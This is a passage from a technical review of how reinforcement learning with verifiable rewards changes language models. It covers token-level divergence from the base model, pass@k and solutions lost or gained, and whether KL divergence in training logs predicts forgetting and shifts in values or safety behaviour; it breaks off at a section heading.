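To measure the difference at each position, Meng and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence. It compares each model with the average of the two, M:

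$$\text{JS}=\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{base}}\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(\pi_{\text{base}}+\pi)$$

Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the same in both directions and is at most ln 2 (about 0.693), even when one model gives a token zero probability.

The last property matters because the researchers usually left out the less likely tokens, as the policies did when writing the solutions. They kept the most likely tokens until their probabilities added up to at least 0.7, then rescaled these to add up to 1. Two three-token examples show how much this truncation can change the result:

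| Base model | Policy | JS, all tokens | JS, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.066 | 0.433 |
| 0.75, 0.15, 0.10 | 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.066 | 0 |

In the first row, the policy's most likely token differs from the base model's, and truncation makes the change look larger. In the second, the policy gives more probability to the base model's most likely token, and truncation hides the change completely. Truncation alone might therefore explain why many positions show no divergence. However, when the researchers repeated the analysis with estimates of the full distributions, the divergence was still very small at most positions.

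### Most positions barely change

Divergence from the base model was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. DAPO has no KL penalty, so a policy can stay close to its base model at most positions without one. The results were similar for other models, including Mistral-Small-24B, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Supervised fine-tuning changed far more token positions than reinforcement learning did. The team fine-tuned the same base model on 42,000 examples from a collection of DeepSeek-R1's responses. The resulting model diverged from the base model throughout its responses, and more often favoured tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. *Sparse but Critical* also reports that, with equal amounts of data and numbers of training steps, the relative change in the parameters was 0.0035 after supervised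 fine-tuning and 0.0014 after reinforcement learning. Part of the difference may come from the training text, since reinforcement learning uses the policy's own responses, while these fine-tuning examples came from another model.

Under both DAPO and SimpleRL, average divergence was highest near the start of a response, where the model chooses an approach, and rose slightly again near the end, where it formats the answer. Tokens at high-divergence positions included function words and reasoning terms, while numerals and operators were common at low-divergence positions. Context mattered more than the word itself. For example, "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence.

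Meng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an upper clipping limit (ε) of 0.28, a setting called clip-higher, and again with 0.2. Clip-higher kept entropy up and changed more positions, but its most extreme changes were smaller than those with 0.2.

#### Which tokens the policy promotes

The base model's entropy only partly predicted where training would change its predictions. SimpleRL mostly changed predictions at positions where the base model was already uncertain, but DAPO also changed some where the base model was confident.

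Meng and colleagues selected positions with a JS divergence above 0.1. At about 30% of them, the policy and the base model had the same most likely token, and only its probability had changed. The policy's most likely token was among the base model's top three at over 80% of the selected positions under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL. Its base-model probability was below 1% at only about 5% of the selected positions under DAPO and almost none under SimpleRL. They conclude that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model, although they note that the rare exceptions may be important for reasoning.

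### Swapping tokens between the models

To test whether the changed positions account for the gain in accuracy, the researchers had the base model write solutions but let the trained policy choose the next token wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. In the reverse experiment, the policy wrote and the base model chose at those positions. The table shows the average number of swaps per response, excluding cases where both models chose the same token.

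| Test and recipe | Policy tokens put into base-model text | Accuracy (%) | Base-model tokens put into policy text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2 to over 25 | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5 to under 8.3 |
| AIME 2024, DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2 to over 44 | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8 to under 8.5 |
| AIME 2025, SimpleRL | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3 to over 14 | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7 to under 4 |
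| AIME 2025, DAPO | 230 (6.5%) | 5 to over 33 | 181 (9.9%) | 32 to under 4.5 |

On AIME 2025, 13 tokens from the SimpleRL policy were enough to make the base model more accurate than the policy. The researchers suggest that combining tokens from the two models may avoid some of the policy's mistakes. Most of the base-model tokens that ruined the policy's solutions looked reasonable, and many seemed interchangeable with the policy's tokens to a human reader.

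Some recovery is inevitable, because if the policy chooses every token on which the two models differ, the mixed text has to resemble the policy's own. The small number of tokens required is the informative result. Accuracy changed gradually as the researchers allowed more swaps, so the gain didn't depend on one decisive word. Even the first few swaps had a measurable effect, because the rest of the solution continued from the altered text.

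The method in this experiment still requires the trained policy, because it uses that policy's probabilities both to find the positions and to choose the tokens.

### Why an average can mislead

A logged reverse KL averages over all positions in the policy's responses, including the many that have hardly changed, so the same value can result from large changes at a few positions or small changes at all of them. For example, if the average is 0.01 nats per token and 98% of positions contribute nothing, the remaining 2% must average 0.5 nats each, enough to raise a token's probability from 10% to about 50%. If the same average were spread evenly, each position could raise such a token's probability only from 10% to 14.5%.

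A laboratory could tell these cases apart by logging high percentiles of the divergence as well as the average. Meng and colleagues did this for checkpoints of a DAPO run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the 95th and 99th percentiles grew faster than the lower ones. Percentiles show that a few positions have changed a lot, but a large change may affect only the wording. Connecting the changed positions to accuracy required the swapping experiments, and connecting them to a refusal or a political stance would require a similar experiment.

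The comparison can also miss solution methods that the trained policy has lost, because it uses text that the policy generated. If the base model often solved a problem by drawing a diagram in words and the policy never does, the text will contain no such solution. To find these losses, researchers have to sample from the base model too.

### Solutions gained and lost

Researchers usually measure this kind of loss with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a question is correct, averaged over the questions in a test. If a model solves a question with probability s on each independent attempt, its pass@k on that question is

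$$1-(1-s)^k$$

Pass@1 measures how reliably a model solves questions, while pass@k at large k measures how many it can solve at all. For example, a model that solves every question on 5% of attempts has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@64 of 96%, whereas a model that always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest has a pass@k of 50% for every k.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) used this measure to argue that RLVR makes a model more reliable without extending the range of questions it can solve. Trained models did better with few attempts, but base models often overtook them with many. The range of solvable questions often narrowed during training, whereas distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, could widen it.

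A single pass@k score can hide losses that gains offset. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, therefore recorded which questions each model solved at least once. They made up to 8,192 attempts per question in mathematics and up to 16,384 on some logic puzzles. The table gives their counts, with percentages calculated from them:

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither | Share of solved questions lost | Share of unsolved questions gained |
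|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 | 6.8% | 5.7% |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 | 0.9% | 1.6% |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 | 0.9% | 3.5% |
| OLMo-2 1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 | 12.0% | 12.2% |

Every trained model lost more questions than it gained. The imbalance was largest for the two versions of ProRL, which NVIDIA trained with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The penalty didn't prevent a net loss, although ProRL might have lost more without it. ProRL started from a model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's responses, so these counts compare it with that model rather than the pretrained one.

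The ratio of losses to gains depends partly on how many questions could be lost or gained. ProRL's starting model had solved 2,563 questions and left 841 unsolved, so ProRL could lose far more than it could gain. As the last two columns show, it lost a slightly larger share of the solved questions than it gained of the unsolved ones. The other models in the table gained a larger share than they lost. The counts are good evidence that some solutions became harder to find, but weaker evidence that RLVR can't add new ones.

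The trained model may still be able to solve a lost question. After 8,192 failures, its true success rate could be as high as 0.037%, using a 95% confidence limit. Testing the same model twice would also make a few rarely solved questions appear gained and others lost by chance, in roughly equal numbers. The excess of 127 losses for ProRL is far too large to be chance, but the excess of 7 for Phi4-Reason-Plus might be.

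ProRL also became much more accurate on the first attempt. On a hard graph-colouring task, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 12% for its starting model, though both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, its first-attempt accuracy was 28%, compared with 4% for the starting model, but with 1,024 attempts the starting model solved 40% of the questions and ProRL only 30%.

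The number of problems a model can no longer solve can grow during training. Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with DAPO and tested it every 30 steps. On the OlympiadBench mathematics questions, the number that the starting model solved but the trained model did not rose from 22 at step 30 to 61 at step 300, while the number newly solved fell from 13 to 5. Pass@256 fell from 88.0% to 79.7% over the run.

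#### Supervised fine-tuning lost fewer solutions

Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one mathematics dataset, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning matched or raised the base model's pass@256 on all six tests, while DAPO lowered it on four. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, DAPO was ahead on the first attempt, at 40.8% against 36.0%. With 256 attempts, DAPO reached 55.2%, the base model 63.2% and the fine-tuned model 66.9%.

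In the token-level comparison, supervised fine-tuning changed far more positions than DAPO, yet here it preserved more solutions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that more divergence means more lost solutions. The two experiments used different model sizes and datasets, so a direct test would have to measure divergence and pass@k on the same models. But a policy could plausibly reword its whole solution and still solve the same questions, or lose some of them after a few decisive changes.

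#### Token entropy and answer entropy

Wu and colleagues also compared two kinds of entropy on mathematics tests. Token entropy is the kind recorded in training logs. Answer entropy measures how evenly 32 responses to a question are spread over different final answers, so it is zero when all 32 give the same answer.

| | Accuracy (%) | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, before and after training | 54.5 to 65.4 | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
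| DAPO-32B, before and after training | 43.0 to 61.3 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |

In both cases, the model became less certain of each token while its final answers became more alike. Agreement is desirable when a question has only one correct answer. On a question that people answer differently, a model could also vary its wording more while reaching the same conclusion more often, and the higher token entropy could be mistaken for a wider range of conclusions.

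### Losing styles of solution

A policy can also keep solving a question but stop solving it in different ways, which pass@k does not detect. Li, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, tested for this using a model prepared to write solutions in SQL, a language for querying databases, in five styles, each with a recognisable opening. They trained the model with GRPO and sampled 32 responses to each question. Most responses used one style after training with the usual reverse-KL penalty, while the model kept far more of the variety with a forward-KL penalty.

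The optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty would have kept equally rewarded styles in their original proportions. The collapse therefore probably came from the training process, unless some styles were correct more often.

#### Rehearsing the original responses

Li and colleagues' method, DPH-RL, applies forward KL only to questions the starting model already answers well. Before training, the model attempts each question eight times. Questions it nearly always answers correctly form an easy set, and harder ones form a hard set. For a Llama model, the threshold was six correct attempts out of eight. The policy trains on the hard set with no KL penalty, while on the easy set it trains to keep giving the starting model's stored correct responses a high probability.

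This works because the forward KL averages over responses from the reference model, so lowering it raises the policy's probability of those responses, much as in supervised fine-tuning. The responses can be generated in advance, so the reference model doesn't have to stay in memory. A second version, DPH-JS, uses JS divergence instead.

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from BIRD, an SQL dataset, and tested it on BIRD and another dataset, Spider. Single-response accuracy in the table comes from always choosing the most likely token.

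| Model | BIRD, single response (%) | BIRD, pass@16 (%) | Spider, single response (%) | Spider, pass@16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO without KL | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| DAPO | 60.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 | 76.7 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL with forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL with JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

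DPH-RL reduced the fall in pass@16 but didn't prevent it. Forward KL had no better pass@16 than reverse KL on BIRD, but it did better on Spider, which wasn't in the training data. Reverse KL also gave the worst mathematics results among the SQL-trained models. After training with GRPO, DAPO or reverse KL, the model could solve only about 85% of the questions it had solved before.

The forward-KL and reverse-KL runs differ in more than the direction of the penalty. The reverse-KL run applied its penalty to all the questions, while DPH-RL applied its penalty only to the easy ones. A better comparison uses runs that divided the questions the same way as DPH-RL but had penalties between reverse and forward KL. Pass@16 on Spider rose from 80.1% to 82.5% to 83.6% as the penalty became more like forward KL, and was 85.7% with forward KL itself. This suggests that direction matters as well as the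 choice of questions. The team ran each SQL method three times and reported the run with the best pass@16 on BIRD, so an average run may have done worse.

How much training narrowed the range of problems a model could solve also depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO raised the average multi-attempt score over seven mathematics tests from 65.4% to 67.7%, but lowered the score on AIME 2025 from 56.7% to 50.0%. For a 32-billion-parameter SQL model, GRPO lowered pass@16 on BIRD by only one point.

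### Evidence that reinforcement learning adds solutions

Pass@k at large k is a flawed test of reasoning because a model can get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would be right about once in 1,000 attempts and almost certainly at least once in 8,192. Some of the questions a base model appears able to solve may therefore be lucky guesses, and a policy that stops guessing would seem to lose them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) argues that RLVR mainly encourages correct reasoning and not only correct final answers. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks may cover only the answer, and that even rare false passes can affect the counts at large sampling budgets.

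A model is less likely to guess correctly by luck when it has to write a program specification, a precise statement of what a program should do. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model learned to write these, first from examples and then through reinforcement learning. Given up to 256 attempts per problem, the final model solved 33 problems that its fine-tuned predecessor never solved, and the predecessor solved only one that the final model didn't. In total, the final model solved 96.3% of the problems and its predecessor solved 85.7%. The gap narrowed as the number of attempts increased, partly because the final model had few problems left to solve.

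In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary RLVR gets no learning signal from questions the policy always fails, including those just beyond its range. Their method finds these questions with 256 attempts each, gives the model worked solutions to a small number of them, and then continues with GRPO. It raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The worked solutions came from a teacher, so the gain can't be credited entirely to reinforcement learning.

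New solutions may also be new combinations of familiar steps. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a puzzle where players combine given numbers to reach a target. They represented each solution as a tree of smaller calculations. Trained models could handle puzzles with more numbers than those used in training and build trees with unfamiliar shapes. According to *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026), experiments suggest that RLVR can teach models to combine skills from pretraining, but it remains unclear to what extent it can teach completely new ones.

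This is compatible with the finding that trained policies mostly choose tokens that are plausible under the base model. Suppose a solution depends on 38 choices, the number of swaps in the first SimpleRL experiment, and the base model would make each one with probability 0.3. It would make all 38 about once in 10²⁰ attempts. The base model would therefore practically never write this solution, even if every token in it is plausible. It might still answer the same question with a different solution that it is more likely to write.

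### What these tests leave out

Most test questions in these comparisons come from mathematics, science, programming and logic, and few involve a recommendation, a refusal or a political stance.

The SQL styles most resemble a preference, since the model had several acceptable options and lost most of them without anyone intending it. But Li and colleagues had taught the model those styles just before reinforcement learning, and identified them by their opening words. Tendencies from pretraining might be more durable.

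Pass@k would also be a poor measure of inherited values, because it shows whether a response still appears at all, while a value in the sense used here depends on how often it appears. If a model took a stance in half of its responses before training and in only 5% afterwards, 64 samples would still have a 96% chance of including that stance at least once, so the counting method used for solutions would usually treat it as preserved.

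## Whether KL predicts lost capabilities

Training a model on one task can make it worse at others, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Laboratories can't test every ability a model had before training, so a warning sign that needs only the training task would be useful. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that the KL between the starting model and the trained one, measured on the new task, predicts how much the model forgets elsewhere. If they are right, the KL in a training log gives some information about forgetting on prompts outside the training set.

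The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task they trained dozens of models with different settings, some by supervised fine-tuning and some by GRPO with no KL penalty. Other models, such as DeepSeek-R1 for mathematics, generated the worked solutions for fine-tuning. The researchers measured forgetting as the fall in scores on six unrelated benchmarks covering common sense, general knowledge, programming, instruction following and common misconceptions.

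As the GRPO models improved at the new task, their scores on the old benchmarks hardly changed. Fine-tuned models reached similar accuracy on the new task, but their scores on the old benchmarks fell much more, especially after training on mathematics. A quadratic function of KL explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models (R² = 0.71). This experiment measured KL from an instruction-tuned model, not from the pretrained model.

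### A toy task with many right answers

Reinforcement learning on language models takes too much compute to repeat hundreds of times, so Shenfeld and colleagues also built a small image task. A network receives an image of a handwritten digit and must output any digit of the same parity. For a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so the task resembles a mathematics problem with several valid solutions.

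They first trained a small network on this task and on recognising items of clothing, with 500 images for each. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at clothing. One fine-tuning method used the label 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd digit. Another used 0 or 4 for even digits and 1 or 5 for odd digits. Varying the learning rate and checkpoint gave about 500 results per method. Forgetting followed the same curve against KL for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with an R² of 0.96.

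The researchers then asked whether fine-tuning would forget less if its labels stayed as close as possible to the starting network. They calculated these labels for each image, which they call the oracle distribution. It is the filtered distribution described earlier, with the wrong answers removed and the right ones kept in their original proportions. Suppose the starting network gives each even answer a probability of 0.18 and each odd answer 0.02 when it sees a 4. A network that learned each set of labels perfectly would have these KL values:

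| Labels for the picture of a 4 | Reverse KL from the starting network (nats) |
|---|---|
| Always 0 | 1.71 |
| 0 or 4, equally often | 1.02 |
| Oracle: all five even digits, equally often | 0.11 |

All three networks would be perfectly accurate. In the experiment, fine-tuning on oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, because the researchers deliberately changed the labels and correctly predicted the result. But the first round of training had also used random labels of the correct parity. The oracle labels were therefore probably close to what the network had already learned, so fitting them would have required little change.

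### Why training on a model's own samples keeps KL low

Supervised fine-tuning can raise the probability of example responses that the starting model would almost never write. Reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy samples. A response with a probability of one in a million will almost certainly not appear in 64 attempts, so training can't reinforce it directly. The policy can still move far from the starting model over many updates, but each update is based on responses the policy already gives.

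GRPO also differs from fine-tuning in penalising wrong answers. Shenfeld and colleagues tested which difference matters by training models on the chemistry questions with four methods. Two used the policy's own samples and two used fixed examples, and one method in each pair penalised wrong answers. Both methods that used the policy's own samples had lower KL and less forgetting, so the source of the responses mattered more than the penalty.

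*RL's Razor* supports this with a theorem about a procedure that repeats two steps. It filters the policy's responses to keep the correct ones, then moves the policy as close as possible to that filtered distribution. Under certain conditions, this leads to the always-correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. One condition is that the family of policies has a convenient mathematical form, which neural networks generally lack, as the paper acknowledges.

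Ordinary policy-gradient training doesn't complete the second half of each step, so it can end at a different policy. If the first two tokens are correct in the three-token policy of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the filtered distribution keeps their 5:3 ratio, or 1.67. In policy-gradient training, the average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are 0.2, 0.2 and −0.8. With a learning rate of 1, the logits change by 0.10, 0.06 and −0.16. The ratio between the two correct tokens rises to 1.73, which favors the more common one even though both are right. This helps to explain why GX-Chen and colleagues saw policies settle on one of two equally rewarded numbers.

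*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same tendency with bell curves. The starting policy has one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. Minimising reverse KL, which corresponds to reinforcement learning, moved the new-task peak to its target and left the old peak largely intact. Minimising forward KL, which corresponds to fine-tuning, reduced the overlap with the old peak by 0.12. When the new target was further away, reverse KL also caused forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* proves a similar result for well-separated peaks, but its reinforcement learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, whereas a reward for correct mathematics answers does not require the model to keep that behaviour.

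### The KL in the paper and the KL in the log

*RL's Razor* describes its predictor of lost capabilities as the KL between the fine-tuned and base policies, but its formula is the forward KL, KL(base ‖ fine-tuned), averaged over prompts from the new task. Training logs usually report the reverse KL, KL(fine-tuned ‖ base), which is also the direction in the paper's theorem.

The researchers compared both directions with other measures on the digit task:

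| Change from the starting network | R² for forgetting |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation (half the summed absolute differences in probability) | 0.80 |
| Internal activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Weights, by three measures | 0.34 to 0.58 |

Reverse KL did almost as well as forward KL on the digit task, so using reverse KL doesn't by itself make a training log uninformative. But that task has only ten possible answers, while a language model has far more possible responses. Reverse KL rises little when a policy drops a minority response, so the two directions could rank language models differently. The table doesn't compare the two directions on language models.

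To measure the quantity in Shenfeld and colleagues' law, a laboratory would have to sample responses from the starting model before training and score the same responses again at every checkpoint.

### Weaker correlations in later experiments

Chen and colleagues tested whether KL predicts lost capabilities in two small instruction-tuned models, one from the Llama family and one from Qwen. They trained each on instruction following (IFEval), general knowledge (MMLU) or the arithmetic puzzle Countdown. The three training methods were fine-tuning on responses from a much larger Llama model, fine-tuning on the starting model's own correct responses (Self-SFT), and GRPO with a KL penalty. The table shows the average fall in accuracy on other tasks, in percentage points, and the forward KL, estimated from 100 examples.

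| Model and method | IFEval: fall | IFEval: KL | MMLU: fall | MMLU: KL | Countdown: fall | Countdown: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B, Self-SFT | 6.9 | 52.4 | 34.6 | 39.3 | 25.3 | 796.7 |
| Llama 1B, larger model's responses | 26.2 | 61.1 | 28.9 | 48.4 | 24.2 | 1,254.7 |
| Llama 1B, GRPO | 1.6 | 2.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 70.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, Self-SFT | 3.0 | 25.0 | 14.0 | 3.0 | 19.5 | 896.1 |
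| Qwen 1.5B, larger model's responses | 6.2 | 47.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 29.5 | 846.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, GRPO | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 34.9 |

Across all 18 results, the correlation between KL and forgetting was 0.52. A straight-line fit therefore explains 27% of the variation, compared with 71% for the curve in *RL's Razor*. The correlation is weak largely because the results combine tasks with very different KL values. The Llama model lost 34.6 points at a KL of 39.3 after Self-SFT on MMLU, while the Qwen model lost 29.5 points at a KL of 846.6 after training on Countdown. Within each training task, the correlations calculated from the table are higher, at 0.75, 0.90 and 0.90, although each uses only six results.

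Even these correlations depend largely on GRPO having both low KL and little forgetting. When Chen and colleagues compared the two fine-tuning methods with each other, the model with the higher KL forgot less in four of the six cases. The GRPO results alone are very little evidence about the relationship, because none of the GRPO models lost more than 1.6 points, although their KL ranged from 0.4 to 70.6 nats. The one with the highest KL improved slightly. An engineer who sees KL rise during a GRPO run can't use a comparison between GRPO and fine-tuning to tell whether that run will forget more than another GRPO run.

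Self-SFT also complicates the oracle result. Its examples are correct samples from the starting model, so they come from the filtered distribution, yet training on them caused severe forgetting. As measured by KL, the trained models did not stay near that distribution. They probably overfitted the stored responses, since Chen and colleagues generated at most five per prompt. A lower learning rate reduced forgetting, but the models then reached lower accuracy. Generating new responses at the start of each pass through the data mostly solved the problem.

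#### Learning from documents

Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal (2026), in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities*, studied models that learn new facts from documents. One dataset, KUP, contains 5,000 invented news passages that contradict what the models already know. The other, BioASQ, contains 3,226 biomedical documents. The researchers measured the average KL per token on the training documents and correlated it with lost accuracy in instruction following and mathematics:

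| Model | Documents | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | KUP | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | BioASQ | −0.54 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | KUP | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | BioASQ | −0.55 | −0.40 |

On BioASQ, three of the four correlations were negative, meaning that models with higher KL tended to forget less. But as Padmanabhan and colleagues point out, each correlation comes from only six models. With six independent results, a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant at the 5% level, and none of these does. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.55 runs from about −0.94 to 0.47. The experiment therefore doesn't establish a negative relationship, but it doesn't support the strong positive one either.

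### What could explain the differences

The digit experiment had nearly ideal conditions for finding a correlation. Every run used the same starting network, training task and test, and the researchers could calculate KL exactly. Their hundreds of results covered a wide range of forgetting. In the BioASQ experiment, some models forgot very little. Ordinary fine-tuning left the Llama model's instruction-following score unchanged at 85.25%. When the true differences are this small, noise in the test scores can easily hide a relationship or reverse its sign.

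Studies also measure KL on different kinds of text. Padmanabhan and colleagues used documents that the model was learning to predict, where some rise in KL is unavoidable because a model that has learned a changed fact must give it a higher probability than before. On a mathematics task with many valid solutions, much more of the KL can be unnecessary. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), a theoretical paper on continued training, assumes a link between KL and forgetting, but only among policies that are equally successful at the new task. This narrower assumption is more plausible because it doesn't compare a model that has learned a great deal with one that has learned almost nothing.

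Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, offer a more basic explanation. Forgetting depends on how the model's behaviour changes on the old tasks, while KL on the new task measures change somewhere else. They prove a limit on forgetting that uses old prompts instead. Let K be the total forward KL per response on those prompts, and let B be the difference between the highest and lowest possible scores. Then

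$$|\text{change in average score}|\le B\sqrt{K/2}$$

A score between 0 and 1 can change by at most 10 percentage points at a KL of 0.02 nats, and by at most 22 at 0.1 nats. At 2 nats or more, the formula gives no useful limit. Luo and colleagues say that KL on the new task can substitute for KL on the old prompts only when the new and old prompts are similar enough. Shenfeld and colleagues considered measuring change on old tasks, but thought it infeasible because a large model has a vast and perhaps unlimited number of them. They also say they have no mechanism to explain why KL on a new task should predict forgetting elsewhere.

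Luo and colleagues dispute the broader claim that reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. They trained vision-language models on five reasoning tasks in sequence, including navigation, geometry and financial charts, and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. They chose recently released datasets because models may have seen older ones in pretraining, which could make those abilities easier to keep. GRPO also weakened instruction following somewhat in Jin and colleagues' mathematics runs.

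### Training with and without the penalty

If a high KL causes forgetting, a KL penalty should reduce forgetting. Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *APO* by training Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small model that answers questions about images, on about 20,000 problems using GRPO, with and without the penalty. Without the penalty, the model's score on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about images, rose faster at first but later declined. With the penalty, the score rose more slowly but kept rising. The penalised model also did better on two general benchmarks of image understanding, and its scores fluctuated less during training.

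Hong and colleagues attribute the later decline to forgetting as the policy moved away from the reference model. The reported scores show what the penalty cost in reasoning:

| Training | MathVista (%) | MathVerse (%) | Textbook questions within MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 35.0 | 60.1 |
| GRPO without KL penalty | 64.1 | 38.9 | 58.9 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 60.5 | 37.5 | 58.2 |
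| GRPO with adaptive KL penalty | 66.1 | 40.1 | 65.2 |

The ordinary penalty roughly halved the gain on MathVista and didn't prevent a small loss on textbook questions. The adaptive version weakens the penalty for correct answers to hard questions. With eight attempts, a correct answer keeps 74% of the usual penalty if half the attempts fail, but 29% if the other seven fail. The adaptive penalty gave the best results in the table, perhaps because it let the policy change where the reference model was weak and kept it close to the reference elsewhere.

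Other comparisons found less benefit from a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues trained models with a penalty (β = 0.05) and without one, and the balance between learning and forgetting was similar except in Llama models trained on instruction following. Luo and colleagues report that GRPO's penalty failed to reduce forgetting and made new tasks harder to learn. When Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning on the invented news, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model kept almost all of its mathematics score, but the 7-billion-parameter version's score still fell from 49.9% to 27.6%.

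The similarity between the training and test prompts may explain some of this. Hong and colleagues' training problems and general benchmarks were both mainly questions about images, so a penalty applied during training could plausibly protect behaviour on the benchmarks. That would fit Luo and colleagues' argument, but nobody has tested it by varying the similarity between the training and test prompts while keeping the model and penalty the same.

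### From capabilities to values

The benchmark in *RL's Razor* closest to inherited values is TruthfulQA, which asks questions that people often answer with a popular falsehood. A lower score could mean that a model has become more willing to repeat such claims. But the correlation uses average forgetting across six benchmarks, which can hide a change in one. If the TruthfulQA score fell by 12 points and the other five stayed the same, the average would fall by only 2. Chen and colleagues included two safety datasets in their average, so it could also hide a change in safety. The next section covers experiments that plot KL against safety scores separately.

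Even a separate TruthfulQA score would not reflect many changes in values, because it measures only whether answers are right or wrong. Suppose a model recommends a strict immigration policy in half of its responses before training and in 90% afterwards. It could still answer every factual question about immigration correctly, and all six benchmark scores could stay the same. Also, forgetting always means a lower score in these experiments, but preferences can change in either direction without becoming better or worse.

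Shenfeld and colleagues report one result on text unrelated to the training tasks. They checked whether random Wikipedia paragraphs that were close together in the starting model's internal representations remained close after training. On a scale where 1 means no change, the reinforcement learning model scored 0.94 and the fine-tuned model 0.56, although both were about equally accurate on the new task. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning leaves unrelated behaviour mostly unchanged. It doesn't establish that training preserves the model's values, since a model could represent a paragraph about immigration in the same way and still make a different recommendation based on it.

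The capabilities a model loses may also have come from alignment training rather than pretraining. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly damaged the skills that instruction tuning had improved. Conversely, instruction tuning had lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a set of difficult reasoning questions from 56.5% to 47.4%, and fine-tuning on the invented news raised it to 53.9%. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained state. They report correlations of 0.56 to 0.98 between the gains from instruction tuning and the later losses, but these are somewhat inflated because both quantities include the same instruction-tuned score.

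If reasoning training had a similar effect on values, measuring KL from both the base model and the instruction-tuned model would help distinguish a return to pretrained tendencies from a move towards something new. KL on prompts that concern values could also give an upper bound on the change. Luo and colleagues' inequality applies to any score with a fixed range, including whether a response refuses a request, so a forward KL of 0.02 nats on a set of dangerous requests would mean that the average refusal rate on them had changed by at most 10 percentage points.

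## Whether KL tracks changes in values and safety behaviour

A model can start complying with dangerous requests while its scores on knowledge and skill stay the same. To learn whether KL would reveal this, researchers have to measure KL and the responses to such requests on the same models. In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) measured both for models that learned safe behaviour first and then arithmetic.

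### Safety reward against KL

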